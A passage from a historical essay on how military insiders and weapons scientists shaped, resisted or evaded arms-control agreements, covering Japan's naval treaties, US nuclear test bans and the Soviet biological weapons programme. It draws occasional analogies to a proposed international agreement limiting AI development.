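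The cabinet had also promised the navy a supplementary budget, if finances allowed, to repair the "defects" that the staff saw in the treaty. This promise helped the treaty through ratification but did not win over its opponents. Katō Kanji lost his post in June but became a military councillor, so he could still influence policy. On 23 July the Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the treaty beyond 1936.

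Other opponents turned to violence. The United Press Association's *The Naval Pact* reported from Tokyo that a naval staff officer killed himself in protest on 20 May. On 14 November a right-wing gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of complications the following August. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered Inukai, by then prime minister, although he had attacked the London Treaty. Time's *Japan All Honorable Men* later reported that a student with a dagger in his sleeve had come to Takarabe's door, and that most Japanese naval officers considered Takarabe a traitor.

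The anti-treaty officers took over the navy by ordinary administrative means. New regulations in 1933 gave the Naval General Staff more say over the size of the fleet. Ōsumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936 and an ally of Katō Kanji, forced supporters of the treaties into early retirement, including Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the vice-minister who had worked for the London Treaty, and Hori Teikichi, who had headed the Naval Affairs Bureau. The people who now advised the cabinet for the navy agreed with the staff.

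### A cruiser heavier than its declaration

Japan's supplementary programme after the London Treaty paid for four Mogami-class cruisers. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so its designers gave these ships fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed on a light cruiser. Japan declared each ship at 8,500 tons, but the actual figure was about 11,000, which also broke the 10,000-ton limit for any cruiser. Across the four ships, the understatement came to about 10,000 tons, equal to a heavy cruiser. From 1939, after the treaties had expired, the navy converted the ships to heavy cruisers by replacing the fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns.

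The heavy cruisers of the Myōkō class, built in the 1920s, had already broken the limit before the Mogami class, at about 11,600 tons. Some of the excess may have been accidental, because warships often turn out heavier than designed, but the Mogami class's 2,500 tons above its declared 8,500 are hard to explain that way.

Under the London Treaty, countries had little chance to check the tonnage of each other's ships. Within a month of starting or finishing a ship, a country had to report the ship's displacement, length, beam, draught and largest gun to the others. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so a country that falsified the tonnage could falsify the other figures to match. True dimensions would have made a rough check easy. A box as long, wide and deep as the Mogami's hull below the waterline would hold about 22,800 cubic metres. A cruiser's hull fills roughly half of such a box,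 so the ship would have displaced about 11,500 tons, far more than the declared figure.

### Why Japan left openly

Cheating on this scale could not give the staff what it wanted. Japan would have needed another 52,500 tons of capital ships, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, to reach 70 per cent of the American tonnage, and six such battleships to match it. A battleship took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, and foreign attachés could count the ships in a fleet. Japan therefore kept to its capital ship total until the treaty expired.

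Japan could hide a battleship's size more easily than its existence. In 1937, when the naval treaties no longer bound it, Japan began building the Yamato, which weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Screens around the shipyard helped keep these figures secret from the United States until well into the war. Under the treaties, such screens might have concealed that a ship was oversized, but they could not have hidden six extra ships.

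Foreign governments could also read Japanese messages. Aberystwyth University reproduces two Japanese telegrams that British codebreakers intercepted during the London conference. The first was a demand for firmness, and the later one showed willingness to compromise. Officials would have risked exposing a large secret building programme whenever they discussed it by telegraph.

Katō Kanji wanted equality for Japan as well as ships. He believed that a sovereign country had a right to it and that an inferior ratio was a humiliation. Secretly breaking the limits would have left the ratio publicly in place, so the naval staff needed a government that would reject the ratio openly.

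Japan demanded naval equality in preliminary talks in 1934. After failing to get it, Japan gave notice on 29 December that it would terminate the Washington Treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty Faction*. The treaty required two years' notice, and it expired on 31 December 1936 along with the main limits of the London Treaty. Japan had already walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit. Its text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, also limited guns to 14 inches, but only if the Washington signatories joined. Japan refused, and by 1938 the remaining parties had raised both limits.

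### Whether the treaties would have ended anyway

Japan's relations with the other naval powers had collapsed for reasons outside the navy's control. In September 1931 army officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the Japanese army used it as a pretext to seize the region. The League of Nations condemned the conquest, and Japan announced in 1933 that it would leave the League. A country that expected to fight the United States found it harder to accept a ratio that had seemed tolerable in peacetime. The American navy had also never built up to its treaty limits, and in March 1934 Congress authorised it to do so. Japan's navy was about to become weaker relative to the American navy, which gave even moderate admirals a reason to want new terms.

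*Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity, also makes the staff look less powerful. It concludes that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and did not start trying to regain it until mid-1933.

The staff's aim nevertheless predated the Manchurian crisis. Fourteen months before the explosion in Manchuria, the Supreme Military Council had declared that the navy opposed extending the London Treaty. Admiral Saitō Makoto, who was prime minister in 1933, traced that year's disputes to Katō Kanji's hostility to Katō Tomosaburō's policy. But the staff had failed to block a treaty in 1930. It succeeded only after the Manchurian crisis and the end of party government in 1932 had removed the politicians who had stopped it.

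The staff probably could not have ended the treaties without that crisis. Even without it, Japan might have refused to renew them unchanged, because even the navy's moderates were dissatisfied. In 1928 a committee dominated by supporters of naval limits called 70 per cent in the smaller types of warship "absolutely necessary" for Japan's defence.

### The British and American admirals

Naval officers in the other countries disliked the treaties too. Many thought that a fleet's size should depend on the threats it faced and that politicians had put savings first. In May 1930 Admiral Pringle, president of the US Naval War College, told a Senate committee that he disapproved of the change in relative strength under the London Treaty, the United Press Association reported. Admiral William Pratt supported naval limits, but he was outside the mainstream of American naval opinion. The British Admiralty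 had wanted 70 cruisers and had to accept 50.

The American and British governments overruled their admirals and stayed in the treaties. The US Senate approved the London Treaty by 58 votes to 9. American and British officers could testify and lobby, but civilians headed their departments, and neither naval staff had a constitutional claim to challenge a treaty in the head of state's name. In Japan, by contrast, the navy minister was an admiral, and the navy could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply one.

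The terms also made compliance easier for Britain and the United States. The two countries had equal shares at the top of the ratio, so their officers had less reason to feel humiliated. Limits saved their taxpayers money, and for years Congress was unwilling to pay for all the ships the treaties allowed. Japan's treaty supporters had to defend a visibly smaller share against a naval staff that could appeal to national pride, and they had fewer legal powers to do so.

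## Nuclear test limits and the American weapons laboratories, 1958 to today

Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, design America's nuclear weapons. During the Cold War nobody outside them could say with the same authority whether a warhead would work, and many of their leaders used that authority to argue lawfully against limits on nuclear tests, through briefings, testimony and allies in government. They did not claim a constitutional veto, as the Japanese naval staff had, or need secret schools abroad, as the German army had. The limits of 1963 and 1974 still let the laboratories test underground, and when underground testing ended they received a research programme worth billions of dollars a year. Even so, the United States has not announced a nuclear explosion since September 1992.

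### Teller and the moratorium

The American public turned against testing in the 1950s because of fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the open air. Support for a ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, argued that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. He made this argument to President Dwight Eisenhower on 24 June 1957 with Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the Livermore laboratory with him, and Mark Mills, a physicist there. They also said that the Soviet Union could test in secret.

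The meeting lasted 40 minutes, according to the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the weapons scientists. Eisenhower ended it by suggesting that America might share the clean bomb with "the other fellow". Outside the office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this was a bad idea. Two days later, Eisenhower predicted a clean bomb to reporters. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had also heard the scientists, and wrote urging him not to change his position on a test ban.

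Eisenhower soon had advice from outside Teller's circle. Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1958) sent the White House a report that March on whether a halt to testing was technically feasible. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, chaired the group. Harold Brown of Livermore was a member, and every member endorsed the report. In the summer, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect underground explosions down to roughly 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

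The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in November. Teller, who had become Livermore's director that year, had opposed a halt but failed to prevent it. Not every bomb designer agreed with him. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, had tried in vain to persuade Nikita Khrushchev to halt testing.

### The big hole

The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors, so the two governments began negotiating a treaty. The Geneva experts had relied heavily on one American underground test. New explosions in Nevada in October 1958 produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton bomb.

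Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who had written a book with Teller, worked out how a country cheating on a test ban could make the tremors weaker still. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes and melts the rock around it, sending strong waves through the ground. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure is then too low to break the rock, which flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that the waves would be about 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could be mistaken for a 1-kiloton one.

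Bethe wanted a test ban, but he accepted the theory and presented it to the Soviet delegation in Geneva. He later wrote that doing so had embarrassed him, because it implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a huge scale.

Scale was a difficulty, because the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the size of the explosion. By the usual rule for salt about a kilometre down, a 5-kiloton bomb needs a sphere 86 metres across, or some 330,000 cubic metres. A 300-kiloton bomb needs sixty times that volume, so the violator would have to dispose of about 20 million cubic metres of salt unnoticed.

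The United States first tested the idea with a nuclear explosion in December 1966. In the Sterling test, engineers set off a 0.38-kiloton bomb in a cavity that an earlier bomb had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than those from a bomb of the same size buried in the salt. That was less than a quarter of Latter's factor, but still enough to make a 5-kiloton test look like one of about 70 tons. Latter's warning was convenient for opponents of a ban and overstated the problem, but the physics was sound. Negotiators couldn't dismiss the warning as lobbying, and they had no measurement to correct his number until three years after the treaty it helped shape.

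### Experiments too small to count

In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, warned that several American weapons might be unsafe. Each weapon contained conventional explosive, which squeezed the nuclear material to start the reaction. If an accident set off that explosive at a single point, the weapon was supposed to produce no nuclear blast. Their analysis suggested that whether it did depended on which point was set off. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the laboratory's own account, reports that the military halted production of some weapons and tightened the rules for handling others.

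Normally the designers would have settled the question with a nuclear test. Los Alamos instead proposed a series of experiments that would begin with too little plutonium or uranium for any chain reaction. Each experiment would use slightly more than the one before, and the series would stop before the energy release reached an agreed limit. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wrote that his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood it.

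Eisenhower approved the plan without announcing it. Each experiment could release no more nuclear energy than the equivalent of one pound of high explosive. Bradbury was told in a message of 31 December 1959 that an experiment of this type was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these "hydronuclear" experiments, the early ones at depths of 50 to 100 feet, and Livermore carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos release was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

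Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the laboratory's experiments until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, mentioned them in a 1976 memoir. Whether they complied with the moratorium depended on what counted as a nuclear explosion, which nobody had defined. Thorn and Westervelt suggest that the term should mean a release of fission energy at least comparable to that of the same weight of high explosive, and the experiments fell far below this. Their reading is reasonable, but the American government was judging its own experiments in secret. The draft AI agreement avoids this particular dispute by setting numerical thresholds for its limits.

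The experiments also kept some designers in practice. Within a year of the halt, much of Los Alamos's testing staff had moved to other work, and the laboratory had to assemble a new team. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that such experiments can delay the loss of design skills under a ban but cannot prevent it.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government ended the moratorium by announcing that it would test again. It carried out about 45 tests in two months, including the largest explosion ever made. President John Kennedy complained that the Soviets had prepared the tests while negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but could not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. Teller had warned of hidden tests, but the Soviets surprised the Americans by preparing in secret and then withdrawing openly. The moratorium made this easy because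 it was voluntary and had no notice period.

### The price of the 1963 treaty

A full ban failed in 1963 because the two sides disagreed about verification, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US arms control agency. The Americans thought seismic signals alone would leave many underground events unidentified, so they wanted a limited number of inspections on Soviet soil each year. The Soviet Union said each country's own means of detection were enough. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession, but the Americans would not go below seven.

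Latter's theory strengthened the American case for inspections. Moscow was reluctant to accept them because it feared that inspectors would spy, not because of the theory. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain therefore left underground tests out of the treaty they signed on 5 August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, made their support conditional on four "safeguards":

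- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting foreign tests

Kennedy agreed to all four. They were concessions to win support for the treaty, and the first two directly benefited the weapons laboratories. Teller still testified against the treaty, while Bradbury supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

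The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out about 680 of them between 1964 and 1992. It averaged 45 a year until 1970, nearly twice its rate in 1951–58, when most tests were in the open air. The treaty reduced fallout, which had worried the public most, but did little to slow the design of weapons. A training cap that won its opponents' support through generous exemptions could likewise do little to slow AI development.

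For the readiness programme, engineers fitted out three aircraft as flying laboratories to observe any new atmospheric tests. The scientists on board realised that the aircraft were also good for watching solar eclipses and got permission to use them for that. By 1974 few officials expected the treaty to collapse, and the programme closed the next year. In 1974 the two powers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, though the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Senate had still not ratified the agreement.

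### Who turned Carter around

After taking office in 1977, President Jimmy Carter sought a ban on all nuclear tests, with no end date. Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, later claimed that he and Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, had talked Carter out of it in a meeting that lasted almost two hours. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, whose department ran the laboratories, had arranged the meeting. "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around," Agnew told Mulkin in an interview in *The View from San Diego*. As evidence, he cited the number of enemies they had made on the other side.

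Agnew gave no date, but accounts of the meeting usually place it in June 1978. By then Carter had begun to retreat. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* describes a White House meeting on 2 May, at which General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, opposed a ban. He cited doubts about verification and the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. He conceded that the directors had been talking about a permanent ban. The Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department wanted to keep tests of 3 to 5 kilotons.

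Harold Brown, the Livermore physicist from the 1958 panel, had since directed the laboratory and was now Carter's defence secretary. He proposed a declared plan to resume testing after the treaty expired, partly because it would help the laboratories keep their staff. In *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*, he also doubted that engineers could confidently adapt existing warheads to new missiles without tests. Carter therefore heard the laboratories' arguments from his own cabinet as well as from Agnew.

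On 20 May Carter replaced the permanent ban with a five-year ban but refused to allow kiloton-scale tests. William Leonard's 2012 Columbia University thesis, based on Carter's papers, shows that this didn't satisfy the opponents. Schlesinger asked again for kiloton-scale tests. At a meeting on 6 July the Joint Chiefs argued for a three-year treaty, and Donald Kerr, a senior Energy Department official, agreed that this was a good compromise. Carter accepted it within days. In August Kerr told Congress that his department would support the treaty only if testing resumed automatically when it expired. Kerr succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos the following year.

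The shorter treaty also meant weaker verification. In *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, Brzezinski (1978), Carter's national security adviser, wrote that the United States would accept ten seismic stations, instead of the fifteen it had proposed, if the treaty lasted three years. Carter wrote "ok" on the draft.

The public argument was mostly about whether old weapons would still work, but privately the laboratory directors were at least as concerned about their staff. Schlesinger (1978) passed on their views that July in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant*. They preferred a three-year test ban to a five-year one because it would delay "the loss of weapons design capability". They expected good people to be hard to keep in either case, so they wanted firm assurances that testing would resume and money to prepare for it. Schlesinger expected the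 harm to safety and reliability to be limited.

Some supporters of a ban hoped for the decline that the directors feared. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1978) imagined a future in which governments lost interest in nuclear weapons and let them become obsolete. Assurances about reliability could not have settled this disagreement, because the directors wanted to keep their design teams together.

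Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked why the laboratories had not routinely tested weapons from the stockpile if such tests were so critical, and added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. Former insiders agreed with him. In August 1978 Bradbury, the physicist Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote to Carter that the country could keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Because the experts disagreed, Carter could not settle the matter by deferring to them.

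Carter's political staff gave him another reason to wait. They wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles and bombers, and feared that a test ban would leave too few votes for it. One adviser warned that disagreement within the administration would make Carter look as though he did not control it. According to Leonard, Carter noted that SALT was more important, and in September he and the Soviet foreign minister agreed to finish it first.

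Agnew's account is therefore too simple. If his meeting took place in June, it cannot explain the cut to five years, and Carter did not give up after it, since on 25 September he told his negotiators to offer a three-year ban. The directors probably helped bring about the second cut and certainly gave the Joint Chiefs their best argument. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, blames a wider set of causes, including doubts about ratification and vigorous lobbying, which he thinks made the president less decisive. He also notes that the debate had shifted from Soviet cheating to the reliability of American weapons. Outsiders could form a view of the seismic stations meant to detect cheating, but they could not examine claims about warheads without access to secret designs.

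Carter had a harder time with his experts than the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had with his. The Soviet Union had insisted on an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which its engineers used for projects such as excavation. The head of its delegation, Igor Morokhov, also ran the programme that carried them out. American negotiators thought his dual role was one reason for the deadlock and raised the matter with the Soviet leadership. Brezhnev, who unlike Carter had no Senate to persuade, offered in November 1977 to suspend the explosions for three years.

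The talks faded after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. President Ronald Reagan ended American participation in 1982. At a 1985 seminar, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that repeated offers to resume had met with "No, No, No".

### Congress stops the tests

The current halt in American nuclear testing began in Congress. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in 1990 and then broken up, and many members no longer saw a need for new warheads. In September 1992 Congress voted for a nine-month pause and at most 15 tests over the few years after that. Leaders of the laboratories and President George H. W. Bush's administration had argued for continued testing. Bush signed the bill anyway, a month before an election, because it also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. President Bill Clinton extended the pause in 1993, and none of the 15 tests took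 place.

Clinton wanted to make the halt permanent through a treaty. Some officials and laboratory leaders hoped the treaty would allow very small nuclear explosions. In 1995 an independent panel of scientists, which included experienced weapons designers, concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without such explosions. Clinton chose a treaty that banned nuclear explosions of any size.

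In return, the laboratories received Stockpile Stewardship, a programme to keep old warheads reliable through computer simulation, experiments without nuclear explosions and regular inspection. The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to compress tiny fuel capsules and eventually cost about $3.5 billion. Los Alamos got a powerful X-ray machine for photographing mock warheads as they implode, and the laboratories bought some of the fastest computers in the world. Since 1997 they have also experimented on plutonium underground in Nevada, stopping short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

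Clinton also promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the energy and defence secretaries could no longer vouch for a crucial type of weapon. This addressed the directors' fear that they would have to guarantee weapons they could not check. The laboratories' leaders accepted the bargain, which is the closest precedent for paying AI researchers to do permitted work.

The money paid for better ways to predict how ageing materials would behave, which designers needed once they could not test. It was also a side payment to the laboratories, which kept their budgets and gave their scientists difficult new problems. Critics complained that parts of the programme had more to do with recruiting physicists than with maintaining bombs. But recruitment was part of the bargain, since weapons scientists had warned in the 1980s that their judgement might fade within three to five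 years without tests.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and a year later asked the Senate to approve it. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, testified in October 1999. They said stewardship was going well and had a good chance of success, but that they could not guarantee it. Paul Robinson of Sandia also warned that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it observed a strict ban while others tested below the level that instruments could detect. The three directors then said in a joint statement that, with full and sustained funding, they were confident they could maintain the weapons without nuclear tests.

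Opponents of the treaty quoted the doubts, and supporters the statements of confidence. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it.

The testimony probably did not decide the result. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican who opposed the treaty, had been collecting votes for months and had enough to block it before the directors spoke. The Republican leadership allowed only a short debate, and relations with Clinton were bitter after his impeachment trial earlier that year. Most senators who wanted to vote no did not need the directors to persuade them, though they could cite the testimony.

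Neither of the rival accounts of the laboratories' power fits this record well. Testing stopped in 1958 and 1992 even though prominent laboratory figures argued against a halt, so the laboratories did not decide policy. Their acceptance of the treaty in the 1990s did not bring ratification either. Each time they seemed to prevail, the Joint Chiefs or a large group of senators wanted the same thing.

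Yet the laboratories did influence presidents' decisions. Kennedy and Clinton both made large concessions to win their cooperation, which suggests that they expected to lose Senate votes if the laboratories openly opposed them. In 1978 the laboratory directors gave a divided administration a technical reason to retreat that its own diplomats struggled to rebut. The laboratories had the most influence when a president needed 67 Senate votes and was not sure of getting them. A president who only had to order a pause could ignore them, as Eisenhower did.

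### How the halt has held

The rejected treaty has never come into force, because the United States and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The halt in testing has nonetheless lasted more than thirty years, partly because Stockpile Stewardship has worked better than its doubters expected. The Pentagon and the Energy Department certify the weapons every year without a test, as Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada pointed out at a hearing (*Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, The Straits Times, March 2026). The laboratories' younger designers have never seen a test, and the laboratories' prestige now depends on showing that simulation can replace explosions.

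The halt also favours the United States, which has carried out about half of all nuclear tests and has the records to use in its simulations. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts say that if America resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

They were responding to President Donald Trump, who had announced at the end of October 2025 that he was ordering nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was hard to interpret. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that he addressed it to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy conducts nuclear tests. Some listeners thought he meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said within days that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

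In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full underground explosions. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", which was close to Robinson's argument in 1999. Both countries deny the charge, and some experts have challenged it. This time the president and his officials were pressing for tests, while the case against testing rested largely on what the laboratories had achieved without it.

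DiNanno put the alleged Chinese explosions in the hundreds of tons. If a cavity muffled a 500-ton explosion as well as the one in the Sterling test did, the explosion would look like a blast of about 7 tons. The treaty's monitoring network of more than 300 stations can detect ordinary explosions well below a kiloton, but it could easily miss one that faint. The United States is studying Latter's method again. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test.

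## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a ban without inspection

The treaty that bans biological weapons gives nobody the right to inspect laboratories. No instrument can show from abroad whether a laboratory is working on vaccines or weapons, whereas seismometers can detect most nuclear explosions from another country. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for the next twenty years. Some of its leading scientists had urged the leadership to build that programme, so this case supports the pessimistic argument about insiders better than the German, Japanese or American cases do.

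### Why the treaty has no inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. The army then destroyed its stocks while reporters watched. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons internationally. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft had provided for on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

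The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, such as testing vaccines, but only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. The treaty does not specify those quantities. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

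The Soviet government had refused inspectors in the nuclear test talks and was unlikely to accept them here. The Americans had little reason to insist, because they had already given up biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon privately called the Convention a "jackass treaty". Inspection would also have been difficult, since the same equipment can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons plant. Without a ban on research, an inspector would often have had to judge what a scientist meant to do with the results. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues contains both provisions that the British lost.

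A later attempt to add inspections also failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that other members had spent years negotiating, and few of them had expected it to reject the negotiations as well (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, 2002). The main American objections, as listed by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, were that the protocol would not catch cheats, would let them claim to be in compliance, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and defence laboratories. AI companies could also object that inspectors who read their code would expose their secrets.

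### Ovchinnikov makes his case

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 book, at almost 900 pages, is the fullest history of the Soviet programme. It draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg works. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) uses the same research to explain why the Soviet leaders expanded the programme just as the Americans closed theirs.

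The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but its biologists had fallen far behind. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist favoured by Stalin and then by Khrushchev, had persuaded both leaders to suppress genetics. The ban on genetics lasted until 1964, and some of Lysenko's followers kept running laboratories afterwards. In the early 1970s, as Western scientists learned to move genes between organisms, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand the underlying biology.

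Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist in his mid-thirties, wanted to close this gap. He had joined the Communist Party in 1962 and risen quickly in science and politics. By the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed to apply the new biology to weapons. He modelled his letter on one in which a physicist had urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons, and he asked for the same kind of long-term commitment and lavish funding.

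Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. He wanted influence, and money to hand out to the laboratories he favoured. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal, but he accepts the motive and calls the tactic "playing the military card".

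Ovchinnikov's argument also depended on a foreign threat. He probably told officials that the American military would use genetic engineering to make new weapons, a claim they could not easily disprove. His most important ally was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a much-decorated army doctor who had directed the existing programme since the 1950s and needed a reason to keep it.

Leitenberg says the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict from that year that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of a new organisation, Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute dates the main decrees to 1973, 1981 and 1985. The originals are still secret, so historians can't settle the chronology.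 But the Soviet government, persuaded by Ovchinnikov, almost certainly decided to expand the programme before it signed the treaty banning such work.

### The size of the programme

Biopreparat began work in 1974. It looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, and parts of it did make them, but it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which Smirnov headed. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran their own parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover.

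Estimates of the staff vary more widely. The usual figure for Biopreparat alone is 30,000 to 40,000. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, puts the whole programme at about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, gives as many as 65,000, but for the whole period from 1928 to 1992. These figures cover different organisations and periods. They also include guards, technicians and people working on ordinary medicines, so the number who knew they were helping to make weapons must have been much smaller.

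The budget is even harder to establish. Alibek has estimated that annual spending peaked at around a billion dollars, but Soviet prices do not convert reliably into dollars, and the official records remain closed. His memoir, *Biohazard*, is a participant's account, which he published in 1999 after moving to the United States, where his reputation rested on the importance of the programme he had left. Other evidence confirms much of the memoir, but Leitenberg found none to support Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles.

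### How the secret held

The programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was illegal. Learning its purpose required a special clearance, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. Some heard parts of the plans informally from military colleagues. In the early 1990s, American researchers questioned former Soviet war planners at length about strategy, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes of results.

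The cover story was believable because the Soviet Union had a large civilian biotechnology industry. Contact with foreign scientists did not expose the deception. In October 1986 an American delegation under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg went to Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons. According to *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences*, a summary of the talks, the hosts received the delegation at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov directed. The institute's present director has named it among those that carried out the secret decrees, though he describes their purpose as "biosecurity".

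The work also attracted scientists because the secret institutes offered good equipment and a chance to catch up with the West after Lysenko had wrecked Soviet genetics. Vladimir Pasechnik, later the programme's first senior defector, said that officials had offered him his own institute in Leningrad and the money to equip it. Anyone who considered revealing the programme had to fear the KGB, the Soviet security service, and a possible death sentence for treason.

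Staff also heard regularly that the Americans were cheating. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they were told this. Some found the briefings crude but had no way to check the claim. Alibek recalls that when he joined, an official told him about the treaty and added that the United States was violating it. He says he believed the official. That account is convenient for him, but it fits what the others reported.

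The American government had encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent reported that a secret American programme continued. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relies on interviews and on the absence of any mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Those papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the absence is weak evidence. The two statements are compatible if the deception affected what the Soviet Union built but not whether it cheated.

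### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in the city, after a mistake by maintenance staff, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

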